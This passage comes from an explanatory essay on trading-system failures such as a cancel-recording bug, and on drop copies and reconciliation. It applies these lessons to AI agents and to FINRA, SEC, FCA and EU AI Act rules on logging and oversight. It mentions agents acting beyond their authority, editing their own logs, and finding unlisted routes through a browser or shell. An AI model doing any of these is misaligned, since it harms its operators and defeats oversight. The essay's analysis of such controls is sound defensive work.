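Suppose a trading program is supposed to buy 1,000 shares at $50. It has a bug that makes it record an order as cancelled as soon as it sends the request to cancel. With invented times, the following could happen:

| Time | Event | Program's record | Exchange's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The program sends the order, and the exchange accepts it | Open | Open |
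| 10:00:05.000 | The program sends a request to cancel | Cancelled, none bought | Open |
| 10:00:05.001 | A seller arrives, and the exchange completes the trade | Cancelled, none bought | Filled, 1,000 bought |
| 10:00:05.002 | The request to cancel reaches the exchange, which rejects it as too late | Cancelled, none bought | Filled, 1,000 bought |
| 10:00:05.003 | The program receives both replies but ignores messages about closed orders | Cancelled, none bought | Filled, 1,000 bought |

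The program is still set to buy 1,000 shares, so at 10:00:06 it buys them on a second exchange. The firm has now bought 2,000 shares for $100,000, but the program's record shows 1,000 for $50,000. The exchange reported every step correctly. The program should have recorded "cancel requested" and waited for the exchange's answer.

With drop copies from both exchanges, a separate risk system would count 2,000 shares, compare this with the program's count of 1,000 and trace the difference to the first order. If the drop copy of the first trade arrived before 10:00:06, the risk system could alert the pre-trade check in time. But the check would block the second order only if a rule applied to it. Another 1,000 shares might be well within the firm's limits, and an order on a different exchange might not look like a duplicate.

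Without drop copies, the firm would probably discover the extra shares when it reconciled its records that evening. If it sold them the next morning at $48, the mistake would cost $2,000.

On the scale of outcome labels, the drop copy counts as "confirmed by the receiving service" and the clearing house's record comes closest to "independently verified". The clearing house's record isn't fully independent, because the clearing house gets its data from the exchange and would repeat the exchange's mistake. The broker on the other side of the trade provides a further check, because it keeps its own records and would object to a trade that never happened. Even a correct report may not be final, because an exchange can later cancel a trade made at a clearly erroneous price.

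### Which parts carry over to AI agents

The shop's refunds are similar enough to stock orders that most of these practices would work for them. The executor can count outstanding refunds towards the limit and reject apparent duplicates. Many payment companies can also send automatic refund notifications to a web address the shop chooses, and these serve as a drop copy if the agent can't write to the system that receives them. The payment company often authenticates the notifications with a key it shares with the shop, so, like the HMAC receipts in NABAOS, they are weaker evidence for an outside auditor.

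Other agent actions are much harder to check this way. A stock order has a few fields, and the most a limit order to buy can cost before fees is its limit price times its quantity. There is no similar way to calculate how much damage a shell command or an email could do.

Outcomes are also simpler in trading. Each child order goes to one venue, and that venue's records determine whether it traded. The return of the coffee machine affected three sets of records, and each may belong to a different company with its own definition of "success". No equivalent of FIX covers all three.

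The biggest difference between automated trading and AI agents may be whether anyone can list every route by which the system can act. Exchanges accept orders only from members and other approved participants, so a broker can list the connections through which its orders reach the market. An agent with a browser and a shell can find routes that nobody has listed. Even with a short list of routes, Knight did not adequately check the last step of one.

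### Regulators on AI agents in finance

US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their work may be hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and restrict them with guardrails, but it doesn't specify who should keep the records or whether a guardrail must be able to block an action.

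In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among the types of AI agent that FINRA's member brokerage firms are beginning to explore, and adds that his observations create no new requirements. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes Steve Randich, another FINRA executive, as saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

The SEC has taken a similar position. Commissioner Hester Peirce said in 2026 that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do, according to the law firm Katten. In October 2026, the SEC announced that its examiners would assess whether firms' use of AI complies with their existing duties and whether their controls match what they tell investors, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. A broker that advertises a guardrail as blocking unauthorised trades would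 therefore be wise to make sure the guardrail can block them.

Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, asked the SEC in June whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs for agents that trade for ordinary investors. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when an investor uses an outside company's agent. I found no public reply from the SEC.

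Rule 15c3-5 has no exception for orders written by an AI agent, so a broker with market access would have to check them like any others. But the rule mainly limits the broker's exposure and protects the market. If an agent misunderstood its user and ordered $5,000 of stock in the wrong company, the order could pass every check the rule requires.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority went somewhat further in guidance published in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and which controls they need to manage the risks "in real time". They must also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all. A monitor like PMON, which fell behind when trading was heavy, would be hard to defend under the real-time requirement.

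### Logging and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more general and sets the same requirements for many kinds of "high-risk" AI system. Article 12 covers logging and Article 14 covers human oversight. Neither requires a log that the AI system can't write to.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* gives the fuller text, which requires the logs to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. But the article doesn't specify who may write to the log or change it, or require outside confirmation of outcomes. An agent that recorded its own actions in a file it could edit might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12, although technical standards or regulators could ask for more. Article 15 requires protection against tampering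 by unauthorised third parties, but doesn't address tampering by the system itself.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises current logging practice for a different reason. It argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly carried out. Recording more about roles, delegation and oversight could help an auditor find out whether a supervisor had reviewed a refund before approving it, but it wouldn't make the log more trustworthy if the agent could still edit it.

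Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, disregard its output and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. It doesn't generally require a check before each action. The difference matters for fast systems like Knight's router, which completed almost 90,000 trades a minute. A person who took a minute to stop it would have been too late to prevent those trades. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

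Neither article applies yet. In 2026, the EU postponed both to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not stock trading or refunds, so the Act wouldn't normally impose these duties on a trading program or the shop's agent. Since 2018, EU investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to follow separate rules under the directive MiFID II. Those rules are closer to Rule 15c3-5 and require firms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.
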